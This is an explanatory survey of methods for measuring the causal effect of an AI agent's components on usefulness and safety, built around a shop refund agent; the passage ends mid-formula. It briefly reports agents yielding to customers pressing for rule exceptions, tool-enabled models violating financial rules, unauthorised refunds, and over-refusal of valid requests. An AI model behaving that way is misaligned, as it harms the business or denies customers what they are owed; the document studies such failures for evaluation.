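# Measuring the causal effect of an AI agent's components on its usefulness and safety

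## What an agent is made of and what a causal effect of one part means

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by searching a database, sending a message or moving money. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and office work, and mostly judge them by the share of tasks they complete. That score measures the whole system. To find out whether a new search tool helped, or whether a safety check prevents harm, an evaluator has to change only that part and compare the outcomes. Statisticians call the resulting difference a causal effect, and they have worked out when a comparison of outcomes measures it correctly.

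### The agent loop

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model and a scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model. The model reads a context, which at first holds its instructions and the user's request, and produces text that contains a proposed action, usually a call to a tool. The scaffold executes the call and adds the result, or an error message, to the context. The model then reads the longer context and proposes its next action. This loop stops when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost, and a grader then scores the outcome. One complete execution is called a run, or a "trajectory" in many papers, and may have a handful of steps or thousands.

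An online shop's support agent, for example, might have a model, a policy search that retrieves passages from the shop's own rules, a web retrieval tool for outside pages such as a manufacturer's warranty terms, an account lookup, a refund tool, and an approval rule that checks every refund the model proposes and either releases or blocks it. A customer writes that a kettle bought seven weeks ago has stopped working and asks for the €60 back. The model first proposes an account lookup, which returns the order record with the date and price. It then searches the policy and finds a passage allowing refunds on faulty goods for 90 days. With both texts in its context, it proposes a refund of €60. The approval rule compares the amount with the order record and releases the refund, the refund tool pays it, and the model writes a reply.

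Each of these parts is a component, meaning something an evaluator can change while keeping the rest. The approval rule is also an action-selection rule, meaning something that decides the agent's next action; the model's own choice counts as one too. Two outcomes matter to the shop: whether the customer received what the policy grants (usefulness) and whether the agent made a payment that the policy forbids (safety). In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) write a run of this kind as a query Q, actions A₁ to A_T, intermediate outputs Z₁ to Z_T and an outcome Y, which is the only one of these that a pass/fail score records.

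### What a pass/fail score leaves open

Suppose the shop's agent resolves 72% of its test requests. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a request succeeds only if the policy search, the refund tool and the approval rule all work correctly, and that these parts fail independently. Agents whose parts have very different success rates can then get the same score.

| Version | Policy search correct | Refund tool correct | Approval rule correct | Final score | Score with a flawless policy search |
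|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 100% | 72% | 80% |
| B | 100% | 90% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| C | 80% | 100% | 90% | 72% | 90% |

A better policy search would add 8 points for version A, nothing for B and 18 points for C, and the shop can't tell from the 72% alone which version it has. In practice the problem is harder, because the parts do not fail independently and one can hide another's fault. For example, the model may notice an irrelevant passage and search again, or the approval rule may block a refund that a wrong passage led to.

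The score also treats all failures alike. An approval rule that errs in 20% of cases may be refusing valid refunds or approving invalid ones, and only the second error makes the shop pay money it did not owe. Kirgis and colleagues found that similar scores concealed a difference of this kind in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, solved roughly the same share of tasks in all five of five attempts. Yet GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the rules, though only 13 tasks tested this. Flaws in the test also affected the score. Errors or ambiguities appeared in 25 of the 50 tasks, and without them the average score across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

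Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the logs, the step-by-step records of what the agent received, did and produced. Logs are good for finding the step where a run went wrong. But Kirgis and colleagues are more cautious about using them to judge the size of an effect, and advise evaluators against making causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

### The effect of changing one component

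The standard definition of a causal effect compares two outcomes for the same individual, the outcome with a treatment, Y(1), and the outcome without it, Y(0). Hernán and Robins (2020) call these potential outcomes in *Causal Inference*, a textbook mainly for health and social scientists. In the shop example, the individual is a request and the treatment might be the approval rule. Let Y be 1 if the agent makes a forbidden payment and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer demands a refund for shoes worn for a year. Without the rule the agent pays, so Y(0) = 1. With the rule it does not, so Y(1) = 0, and the effect for this request is Y(1) − Y(0) = −1. For the kettle request, both outcomes are 0, so the rule has no effect.

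Evaluators usually want the average effect over all requests, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. If 12 requests in 100 would end in a forbidden payment with the rule off and 3 in 100 with it on, the average effect is −9 percentage points. If the rule also blocks some valid refunds and lowers the share of correctly resolved requests from 80% to 76%, its effect on usefulness is −4 percentage points, and the shop has to weigh that loss against the reduction in forbidden payments.

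A live customer goes through the agent only once, so one of the two potential outcomes is never observed. On a test system, the evaluator can reset the database and repeat the request, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. But a language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so a second run may differ even if nothing has changed. Hernán and Robins allow for this by letting a potential outcome be a probability. For example, a patient might have a 90% chance of dying if treated and a 10% chance if not. Their basic definition also assumes that one individual's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which an agent can violate if it carries memories from one customer to the next.

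*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) shows how large the effect of one component can be. Yu gave two models the same prompts and rules in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios, once as plain chatbots and once with access to tools. Both models followed the rules every time as chatbots, but violation rates rose to as much as 85% when they had tools.

Such an experiment differs from reading a log because the evaluator sets what the agent does instead of only observing it, which causal notation marks with the operator "do". Suppose the shop's agent uses the web mostly when the policy search has found nothing useful. P(success | web) is the success rate among runs in which the agent happened to use the web, and it will be low because those requests were difficult to begin with. P(success | do(web)) is the success rate if the evaluator makes the agent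 use the web in every run. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry, but not if they have just switched it on themselves. Similarly, a web call in the log is a sign that the policy search probably failed, unless the evaluator forced the call.

In the formal framework of *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), each variable has a function that computes its value from its causes, and do(X = x) replaces X's function with a constant. A "soft" intervention replaces it with another function, which may still depend on the same causes. Most changes to an agent's components are soft. For example, the output of a stricter approval rule still depends on the proposed refund, and a new retriever's results still depend on the query.

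A causal graph records which variables directly influence which. For the web tool, the graph has arrows from the request to the policy-search result, from that result to both the web call and the final outcome, and from the web call to the outcome. It omits, for now, any other ways the request may influence the outcome. Intervening on the web call removes the arrow that points into it and, according to *Causality, mediation and time*, changes nothing else in the system. With software, the evaluator needs to check that nothing else has changed, because switching off web retrieval might also delete three paragraphs of tool instructions from the prompt.

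Everitt and colleagues had already used graphs called causal influence diagrams, in which some nodes stand for decisions and others for goals, to work out what a system trained towards those goals would have an incentive to respond to or control. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, later had language-model agents draw up such diagrams of their tasks to help them act more safely. This differs from measuring what a component contributes.

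### Confounding, and how randomisation removes it

In the web example, the policy-search result influences both the web call and the outcome. Hernán and Robins define confounding by this structure, a common cause of treatment and outcome. The common cause creates a second connection between the two, called a "backdoor path", which looks like an effect in the data. An evaluator who has recorded the policy-search result can block this path by comparing only runs where that result was the same. Together, the variables held fixed must block every backdoor path, and none of them may be something the treatment changes. Run length, for example, must not be held fixed, because a web call makes a run longer.

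Randomisation prevents confounding without requiring a complete list of common causes. For example, once the policy search has returned, a program can flip a coin, forcing a web call on heads and withholding it on tails. Useless search results then turn up about equally often in both groups, as do other common causes, including those nobody recorded. Hernán and Robins call such groups exchangeable, meaning that the expected result would have been the same if the evaluator had swapped which group got the web call. The probability of forcing the call can also depend on the search result. An evaluator could force it in 75% of the runs with a useless result and in 50% of the others, provided the analysis compares forced and withheld calls separately for each kind of result.

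Routers show how badly an unrandomised log can mislead. A router is an action-selection rule that sends each request to one of several models, typically to save money. Frauen and colleagues use it as their leading example. Say the shop installs a router that tends to send easy requests to a small model and hard requests to a large one. After 1,000 requests, 600 easy and 400 hard, the log shows the following.

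| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 540 runs, 90% resolved | 40 runs, 40% resolved | 580 runs, 86.6% resolved |
| Large model | 60 runs, 95% resolved | 360 runs, 60% resolved | 420 runs, 65.0% resolved |

The large model does better than the small one on both easy and hard requests, even though it is almost 22 points worse in the last column. If every request had gone to the large model, it would have resolved 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%; the small model would have resolved 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. If difficulty is the only common cause, the effect of using the large model is +11 points. A router that flipped a fair coin would have given each model about 300 easy and 200 hard requests, and the raw success rates would have been close to 81% and 70% without any correction. Hernán and Robins give a hypothetical medical example of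 the same problem, in which aspirin halves the risk of death but patients on aspirin die 1.5 times as often as the rest, because doctors prescribe it to those at highest risk.

The correction worked here because the log recorded difficulty and 40 hard requests went to the small model. Without those 40 runs, the log would contain no information on how the small model handles hard requests. Every option being compared must have some chance of occurring in every relevant situation, a condition statisticians call positivity.

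It is harder to say how much this matters for real routing decisions. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) took a benchmark with answers from 13 models to 44,241 prompts and simulated a log by keeping one model's answer per prompt. When cost was ignored, a router trained on that log without correcting for how models were assigned scored 66.9. A fairly simple correction raised the score to 83.3, and their best causal method scored 85.0, close to the 86.0 of a router trained on all the answers. The gap between the uncorrected and corrected routers is large, but the simulated log favoured models that were more accurate on each prompt, and a working router does not have that information in advance.

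Difficulty is not always the confounder. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on single questions. They found that the choice of model was at most weakly associated with difficulty, with no association above +0.20 on a scale from −1 to +1. In most settings the choice depended much more on which benchmark the question came from. A shop with such a router might have all its billing questions sent to one model and all its delivery questions to another. An evaluator who adjusted only for difficulty would then be adjusting for the wrong variable, and the error could go in either direction. Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to remove confounding from router logs.

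### Where the question comes from

Frauen and colleagues, a group centred on LMU Munich, published their research agenda in May 2026 for that year's KDD, a data mining conference. It contains no experiments. They write that final pass/fail scores are often insufficient for evaluating agents, and call for research on how interventions on tools, retrieval policies and action-selection rules affect usefulness and safety. They name two difficulties that don't arise with a single routing decision. One is mediation, since a component often affects the outcome indirectly, as a retriever does through the text it returns. The other is dynamic confounding, in which earlier decisions change the state that shapes both later decisions and the outcome. They add that alternative settings may never occur in the logs, and that full runs are expensive.

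Developers have long compared agents with and without a given part, and several research groups have run randomised trials of whole configurations. Such trials measure a configuration's average effect over a complete run, which isn't enough to decide whether the shop should check a particular refund at a particular point in a conversation. In *Knowing When to Intervene* (November 2026), Sawarni, Xing and colleagues at Stanford studied this narrower question by randomising the review of individual tool calls within each run of a customer-support agent much like the shop's. The effect of a review varied substantially with the kind of call and the state of the run, so an average over whole runs would have hidden much of what an operator needs to know.

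## Stating the question: which change, compared with what, on which outcome

"Does web retrieval help?" is too vague to test. An evaluator has to choose a unit (the thing the change acts on), an intervention, a comparison condition and an outcome, and different choices can lead to opposite answers about the same agent.

### A configuration, a decision or a past run

If the shop is deciding whether to give its agent web retrieval, the unit is the whole configuration, and the evaluator compares average results over many requests with and without the tool. If it is deciding when a person should check a refund, the unit is a single decision, given everything that has happened in the run so far. If the agent sent €200 to the wrong customer, the unit is that one run. The shop then wants to know which step, done differently, would have prevented the payment, and the answer may not hold for any other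 run.

An evaluator should also know whether the aim is to decide on a change or to explain its effect. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, distinguish whether a replacement improves the task outcome from whether better decisions by the new component account for the improvement. They examined 94 records of comparisons and diagnostics from 42 studies. Only 33 compared task outcomes after running the changed agent, and only nine of those documented that whatever followed the decision, such as the text of a warning, had stayed the same. They chose the records for their relevance, so these counts are not rates for the whole field.

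### Six operations

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines five operations on a step of a recorded run. The evaluator can let the model choose its action again with nothing else changed (resampling), set the action (forcing), replace a tool's result, edit the context, or swap the policy (whatever picks the actions, not the shop's refund policy). After any of these, the agent decides all later steps afresh. Evaluators of whole configurations more often use a sixth operation, removing a component. The six look like this in the shop's agent.

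| Operation | Tools | Retrieval | Action-selection rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample an action | Let the model choose again whether to call the web tool | Let the model write its search query again | Let the model propose its next action again |
| Force an action | Make or forbid a web call | Send a fixed query | Release or block a refund whatever the approval rule decides |
| Replace a result | Return an altered account record | Return a chosen passage | Change the message the model gets after a block |
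| Edit the context | Reword the tool's description | Delete a passage found earlier | Change the instructions on when to offer refunds |
| Swap the policy | Let another model decide on tool calls | Let another model write the queries | Use a stricter approval rule from this step on |
| Remove the component | Take the web tool off the list | Switch off the policy search | Switch off the approval rule |

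Resampling a step shows how much the outcome depended on chance from that step onwards. If the agent makes a forbidden refund and then avoids it in 17 of 20 fresh attempts from the same point, the refund was not yet inevitable. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that if the model picks the same action every time, resampling changes nothing and the measured effect is exactly zero, however much the action matters. Evaluators should therefore report how often the new action differed from the old one. If it never differed, they have to force a different action to measure the effect.

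*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tests a context edit by copying runs at the point where the agent's context was replaced and it had to rely on its saved notes. Some copies kept their own notes, some got blank ones, and some got notes of matching length from a different task. Success fell by 14.1 points with blank notes and by 11.5 points with notes from a different task, so most of the benefit came from what the notes contained.

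### The objection to removal

Mahale avoids removing components altogether, because removal puts the agent in a situation it was not built for. Suppose the evaluator switches off the shop's policy search but leaves an instruction to check the policy before every refund. The model may call the missing tool, get an error message and try again until it runs out of steps. The drop in performance then includes the effect of these failed calls as well as the loss of the policy text. If the shop intends to run without the component, however, removal is the right comparison, provided the evaluator also updates the prompt as the shop would.

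Removing a component can also mean different things when other parts depend on it. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied their research group's security gateway, which screens an agent's inputs for attacks and sends borderline cases to a classifier. On 25,000 prompts, switching off the classifier changed 674 decisions if the borderline cases passed to the rule for allowed inputs, 135 if they stayed unresolved, which usually meant a block, and 12 if the gateway used its own fallback. When they instead left the classifier in place and fixed its answer to "malicious" or "benign", they found that its answers could affect at most 152 decisions. The shop would face the same choice with its approval rule, since switching the rule off could mean that every refund goes through or that none does.

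An off switch may also change too much or too little. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) reports both problems. Nothing had ever read the records that the memory component wrote, so both sides of the earlier comparisons had run without memory. The original switch had also moved the agent to a different execution environment and changed its source of evidence.

### Placebos, inert tools and weaker versions

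An evaluator can replace a component, rather than remove it, with something that keeps its form but lacks the feature under study. For text, this can be a placebo of equal length. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested "skills", files of instructions that developers add to a coding agent's prompt, on 1,000 web-development tasks. They compared each skill with no skill and with an irrelevant skill whose length was within 5% of the original. With Claude Sonnet 4, the relevant skills lowered the share of tasks solved within two attempts by 4.2 points, and the irrelevant ones lowered it by 3.3, so most of the harm came from adding a long block of text. With GPT-5.1, the corresponding losses were 1.3 and 0.2 points, which suggests that the content caused the harm, although the total loss was too small to rule out chance.

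A placebo may have effects of its own. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced part of an agent's summary of its situation with invented, irrelevant facts. The agent then made more retrieval calls in all 20 repetitions, and 18% more than with no summary. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a memory about houseplants had no detectable average effect on which news outlets six models cited, but it seemed to make one of them, Fable, include right-leaning outlets more often. An evaluator therefore needs to test the agent with the real component, with the placebo and with neither.

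For a tool, the equivalent is a version that the model can call but that does no useful work, such as the stub tools in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), which all return the same result. The shop could give its agent a web tool that always returns "no relevant pages found". Comparing this with the real tool measures the value of the pages, and comparing it with no tool measures the effect of having a web tool at all. The second effect may be substantial. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), much of the change in how models refused harmful requests appeared as soon as they had a tool available, before anyone told them to use it.

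For an action-selection rule, the natural comparison is a weaker rule that intervenes equally often, such as an approval rule that blocks the same number of refunds at random. Zhang and Chang show why the response to a block also has to stay the same. Let μ(d, r) be the average outcome with decision rule d and response r, where 0 marks the old version and 1 the new. If the shop changes both, the total effect splits as follows:

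μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀) = [μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₁)] + [μ(d₀, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀)]

Suppose the old approval rule returns only the word "refused" to the model when it blocks an action, and the agent resolves 70% of requests. Adding an explanation to those refusals raises this to 75%, and replacing the old rule with a new one that gives the same explanation raises it to 76%. The new rule and explanation together gain 6 points, but only 1 comes from the new rule's better decisions. If the old system had no approval rule, it would have no refusals to explain, so this calculation would attribute the whole gain to the new rule.

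Zhang and Chang studied monitors that warn an agent when something has gone wrong. The monitor and its recovery advice together raised the share of completed workflows from 10.9% to 28.1%. But when they moved the same number of warnings to other points in the run, they found no detectable difference. The original timing was better by 0.88 points (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14). The advice seems to have mattered more than the timing, but the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate timing effect.

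### What happens after the intervention

An intervention partway through a run has a well-defined effect only if the evaluator specifies what happens at later decisions. Suppose the model proposes a forbidden refund, which the shop can send to a reviewer. The reviewer always blocks such refunds, but after a block, the model tries once more half the time. If the first proposal isn't reviewed, the agent always makes the payment.

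| Later proposals | Forbidden payment if reviewed now | Effect of reviewing now |
|---|---|---|
| Never reviewed | 50% | −50 points |
| Reviewed on a coin flip | 25% | −75 points |
| Always reviewed | 0% | −100 points |

The assumption in the left column is a continuation rule, which Sawarni and colleagues build into their definition of the effect. They write Yₜ(a; π) for the final outcome if the evaluator sets the intervention at decision t to a (1 for a review, 0 for none) and follows rule π afterwards. The effect is the average of Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) over runs with the same history h up to that decision, which statisticians call a blip effect. Medical researchers face the same issue in trials that randomise each participant's treatment many times. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) defines the effect of a treatment assuming no further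 treatment for a set number of time points.

The continuation rule should match what the shop plans to do. If the shop can review only one proposal per conversation, it needs to know the effect of that review when no others follow. If it wants to know whether to review every refund proposal, it should compare that policy with never reviewing, over whole runs. Sawarni and colleagues note that adding up the effects of single reviews doesn't generally give the effect of the whole policy, because each review changes which proposals come later.

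### Usefulness, safety and cost

Suppose giving the shop's agent web retrieval raises the share of resolved requests from 60% to 66%, but also raises the share of requests that end in an unauthorised refund from 2.9% to 8.2%, perhaps because the model applies a manufacturer's generous refund terms instead of the shop's. One way to combine these results is to multiply the unauthorised-refund rate by a weight and subtract the product from the resolution rate.

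| | Web off | Web on | Effect of web retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests resolved | 60% | 66% | +6.0 points |
| Unauthorised refunds | 2.9% | 8.2% | +5.3 points |
| Combined score, weight 1 | 57.1 | 57.8 | +0.7 |
| Combined score, weight 2 | 54.2 | 49.6 | −4.6 |

Web retrieval resolves 60 more requests per thousand but causes 53 more unauthorised refunds. With a weight of 1, it gets the same score as a harmless new reply template that resolves seven more requests per thousand. Above a weight of about 1.13, its score becomes negative, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the chosen weight. The shop may still need to trade one effect against the other, but it can only do so sensibly if it sees them separately. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) goes further and does not allow gains in usefulness to offset authorisation violations.

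Measuring only safety is just as misleading, since an agent that refuses every request makes no forbidden payments. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 60% of the core benchmarks it covers measure only unsafe behaviour. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports excessive refusals separately from both usefulness and unsafe behaviour. For the shop, the rate of excessive refusals would be the share of valid refund requests the agent turns down. Zhang and Chang describe a simulation in which removing a rollback feature left error containment at 99.5% but cut task success from 83.3% to 2.6%.

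Cost should also be reported separately, and it should include failed attempts. If an average request costs 6 cents without the web and 9 cents with it, the cost per resolved request rises from 10 cents to 13.6. Yang and Fan found that skills raised the number of tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) by 72% to 394%, while average success fell.

### Rules, judges and human labels

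A program can detect unauthorised refunds by comparing each payment with the order record and the refund rules. Shah prefers such rule-based scores because a language model acting as judge adds its own errors. But rules catch only the kinds of fault that their writers anticipated. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), an eight-rule checker caught every fault of four types and none of two others. An extra rule about the order of tool calls caught all 50 wrong-tool cases, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the original checker had passed.

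Some outcomes, such as whether a reply explained the warranty correctly, are hard to reduce to rules, so evaluators often use a model to judge them. The judge's errors would cancel out in a comparison if they were equally common for both versions of the agent, but a component can easily make them more common for one. For instance, web retrieval may make replies longer and better referenced, and the judge may rate them higher for that reason even when they are wrong.

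A small sample of runs with human labels can correct this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled runs from its average score over all runs. Suppose a judge scores 2,000 runs of each version of the shop's agent, and people label another 200 of each, chosen at random.

| | Web off | Web on | Difference |
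|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved, according to the judge | 68% | 80% | +12 points |
| Judge's average error on labelled runs | +8 points | +14 points | |
| Corrected estimate | 60% | 66% | +6 points |

The judge alone would have put the effect at 12 points, double the corrected estimate of 6. Labelling only the version without the web would not have helped, because subtracting the same 8-point correction from both versions leaves the difference at 12. If the judge wrongly passed 20 labelled runs and wrongly failed 4 with the web off, and wrongly passed 32 and wrongly failed 4 with it on, the 95% interval for the corrected difference is about 6 ± 7.7 points. This includes zero, so the shop would need more labels to be confident that web retrieval helps. Using the 400 human labels alone would give about ± 9.4 points, so this judge adds some precision, but not much.

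Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a more elaborate correction on 4,961 chat prompts, each answered by five model configurations. They used GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and treated scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, as correct. They used a subset of answers to learn how the judge's scores translated into GPT-5's, applied this to the rest, and then corrected for the average remaining error. In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value, whereas the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. The correction improved rankings less, since raw scores already put 90.9% of pairs of configurations in the right order and the best corrected method averaged 94.4%. With GPT-5 scores for 5% of the full set of answers, that method reached 99% at about a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 throughout.

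Landesberg and Narayan learned the translation on one configuration and then checked whether it held for the others. It failed for a model told to give unhelpful answers, whose corrected scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend 50 to 200 trusted labels per configuration for this check. The experiment is only indirect evidence for the shop, because it used single chat replies instead of agent runs and another model instead of human experts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in human labels also carry over into the correction. If the people labelling the shop's runs don't know the warranty rules, the corrected score will measure agreement with their mistaken labels.

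## Making a run repeatable enough to compare two versions of it

To find out what reviewing one refund proposal changes, the shop needs a run with the review and one without it, both starting from the same conversation and order records. It can create them by forking, which means copying a run at one step and letting the copies continue separately. If the copies differ in anything besides the review, the comparison also includes the effects of that difference.

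### How to fork a run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, divide what an evaluator has to restore into three parts. The history is the text in the model's context. The environment state is everything the tools act on, such as the order database. The process state belongs to the running programs and includes open files and the position of each random-number generator. Their paper and the record-keeping rules that Mahale proposes lead to roughly this procedure:

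1. During the original run, record everything that might come out differently next time: the model's outputs, the tools' results, the random seeds, and the versions of the model, software and hardware.
2. At the step of interest, save the history, the environment state and the process state.
3. Let the original run continue to its end. This is the live run.
4. Restore the saved state in a new process and let it continue without any change.
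5. Measure how often the restored continuation agrees with the live one, and compare the result with a threshold chosen in advance.
6. If the agreement is good enough, restore the state again, intervene, and compare the outcome with that of an unedited restored copy.

Several earlier methods restart agents from intermediate steps, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported the measurement in step 5.

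The model doesn't have to reproduce its own outputs from before the fork, because the evaluator can feed the recorded ones back in. Some researchers also rebuild the environment by executing the recorded tool calls again from a clean start. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that Min and colleagues did this at 590 points in their runs, but checked only that both versions had executed the same commands. The same commands can lead to different states, for example if a call that worked the first time fails the second time.

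The intervention also has to leave the agent in a situation that could really occur. Suppose the agent paid a refund by mistake, and the shop wants to know how the conversation would have gone without the mistake. If the shop deletes the refund only from the conversation history, it will still be in the database, and the history the agent reads won't match what its tools return. The shop should fork the run before the refund, or change the history and the database together.

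### Copies that agreed with each other but not with the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether saved states with identical hashes (short fingerprints computed from the saved data) continue the same way. They used 24 states from a benchmark whose tools can fail at random. A fixed program chose every action, so no language model could add randomness. They restored each state five times, giving each new process the same random seed as the original.

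| | Tools fail in 5% of calls | Tools fail in 20% of calls |
|---|---|---|
| States where the five copies disagreed with each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| States where the restored run differed from the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after also saving the random generator's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| States where the final score differed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A random number generator works through a long list of numbers determined by its seed, and the program takes the next number whenever it needs one. By the time of the fork, the live run had already used part of the list. The restored copies had the right seed but started at a different place in the list, so their tools failed at different moments from those in the live run. The copies agreed with each other because they all started at the same place. Hashing can only detect changes to saved fields, so it missed this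 difference because the generator's position wasn't saved. In a separate check, it caught all 45 changes that Pakhomov and Nijkamp deliberately made to saved fields.

The problem did not show in the final scores because the program retried each failed call up to ten times. Even with a 20% failure rate, ten failures in a row happen about once in ten million tries, so every run eventually succeeded. The shop's agent might react differently. For example, if a refund call times out after the payment has gone through, an agent that retries it will pay twice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how much such differences would change a language model's behaviour. Still, their result is a good reason to compare individual tool calls and the final database as well as the score.

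AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, had a second fault. Copying the saved database files back had no effect because the program was still using a version in memory. No error message appeared, but a check of the restored database revealed the problem.

### Exact replay and equal distributions

In an exact replay, the restored run takes the same actions and gets the same results as the live run. A weaker requirement is that both have the same distribution, meaning that every possible continuation is as likely in the restored run as in the live run, although any two runs may differ.

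Estimating an average effect only requires running the two versions under conditions drawn from the same distribution. This is enough for the effect of web retrieval on the share of resolved requests, and for the blip effect of reviewing a refund at a given point in the conversation. The shop needs exact replay when it asks about one particular run, such as whether a customer would still have received a forbidden payment if the policy search had returned a different passage and everything else, including the random draws, had stayed the same.

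Requiring live and restored continuations to have only the same distribution of outcomes is a weaker standard than exact replay, but it can take many runs to check. If about 70% of runs succeed, the shop needs about 650 live and 650 restored continuations to estimate the difference in success rates to within 5 percentage points. Faults in an exact replay show up after a few runs.

The fault in the 24 states could also make an average less reliable. Suppose the shop restores a state 20 times with the same seed to estimate how often a forbidden payment follows. All 20 copies draw their tool failures from the same place in the same list, so the shop has 20 samples of the model's choices but in effect only one of the tools' failures. Its confidence interval would be too narrow. To estimate an average, the shop should give each copy its own seed.

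### Why temperature zero does not make a model repeatable

The temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested this by sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

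A model can give different answers to the same prompt because computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model server processes several users' requests in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The number of other requests can therefore change the last digits of a token's score, and so change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers to the same prompt were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to between 42 and 55.

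In an agent, one changed token can lead to a different tool call and then to a different run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced this variation, but it did change how the agents behaved. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero with the same scaffold. An evaluator who picks temperature zero for repeatability may therefore measure a different agent from the one in use, with as much noise as before.

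Runs are easier to repeat when evaluators host the model themselves. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time replays exactly with a fixed seed, because the batch never changes. The hardware must also stay the same, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers change with the number and version of GPUs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced all 34 model calls on a server they controlled, but none of four calls to a model hosted by another company, though four is a tiny sample.

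Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes meant to give the same output whatever the batch. When an evaluator forks a run, though, the restored copy may read back in one pass the text that the live run produced one token at a time, and the two can round differently. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes for this problem. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four setups tested gave identical scores in all 384 comparisons, and the fourth did so in only three. With Gemma 3 4B, none of the four matched every time, and the best matched in 192 of 384. Many of these mismatches may be too small to change a token, but an evaluator can't assume that a "deterministic" mode makes a restored run exact.

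Speed has been the other obstacle. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the usual fix can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%, and *LLM-42* (2026) that a single request needing it can slow a whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* instead uses scheduling and padding to keep batches the same shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size of the runs under comparison. The most promising numbers so far are in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Its system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes. It also exactly replayed seeded runs of models up to Llama 3.1 70B, even when a different share of the text was read back in one pass.

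None of this helps a team whose model provider doesn't offer such a mode. The team can still feed back the recorded outputs up to the fork, run many continuations from there and compare averages. Mahale would not report any effect smaller than the disagreement between unedited replays. That rule is sensible for a claim about a single run but seems too strict for an average, because random disagreement averages out as the number of runs grows, leaving only systematic differences between live and restored runs.

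### Giving both versions the same luck

Most agents run at a temperature above zero, so every token is a random draw. If two versions of an agent use separate draws, part of the difference between them is luck. Common random numbers, an old technique from simulation, reduce this by giving both versions the same draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, state the gain for two versions with outcomes Y₁ and Y₀ as

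variance of Y₁ − Y₀ with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance of Y₁ and Y₀ with shared draws

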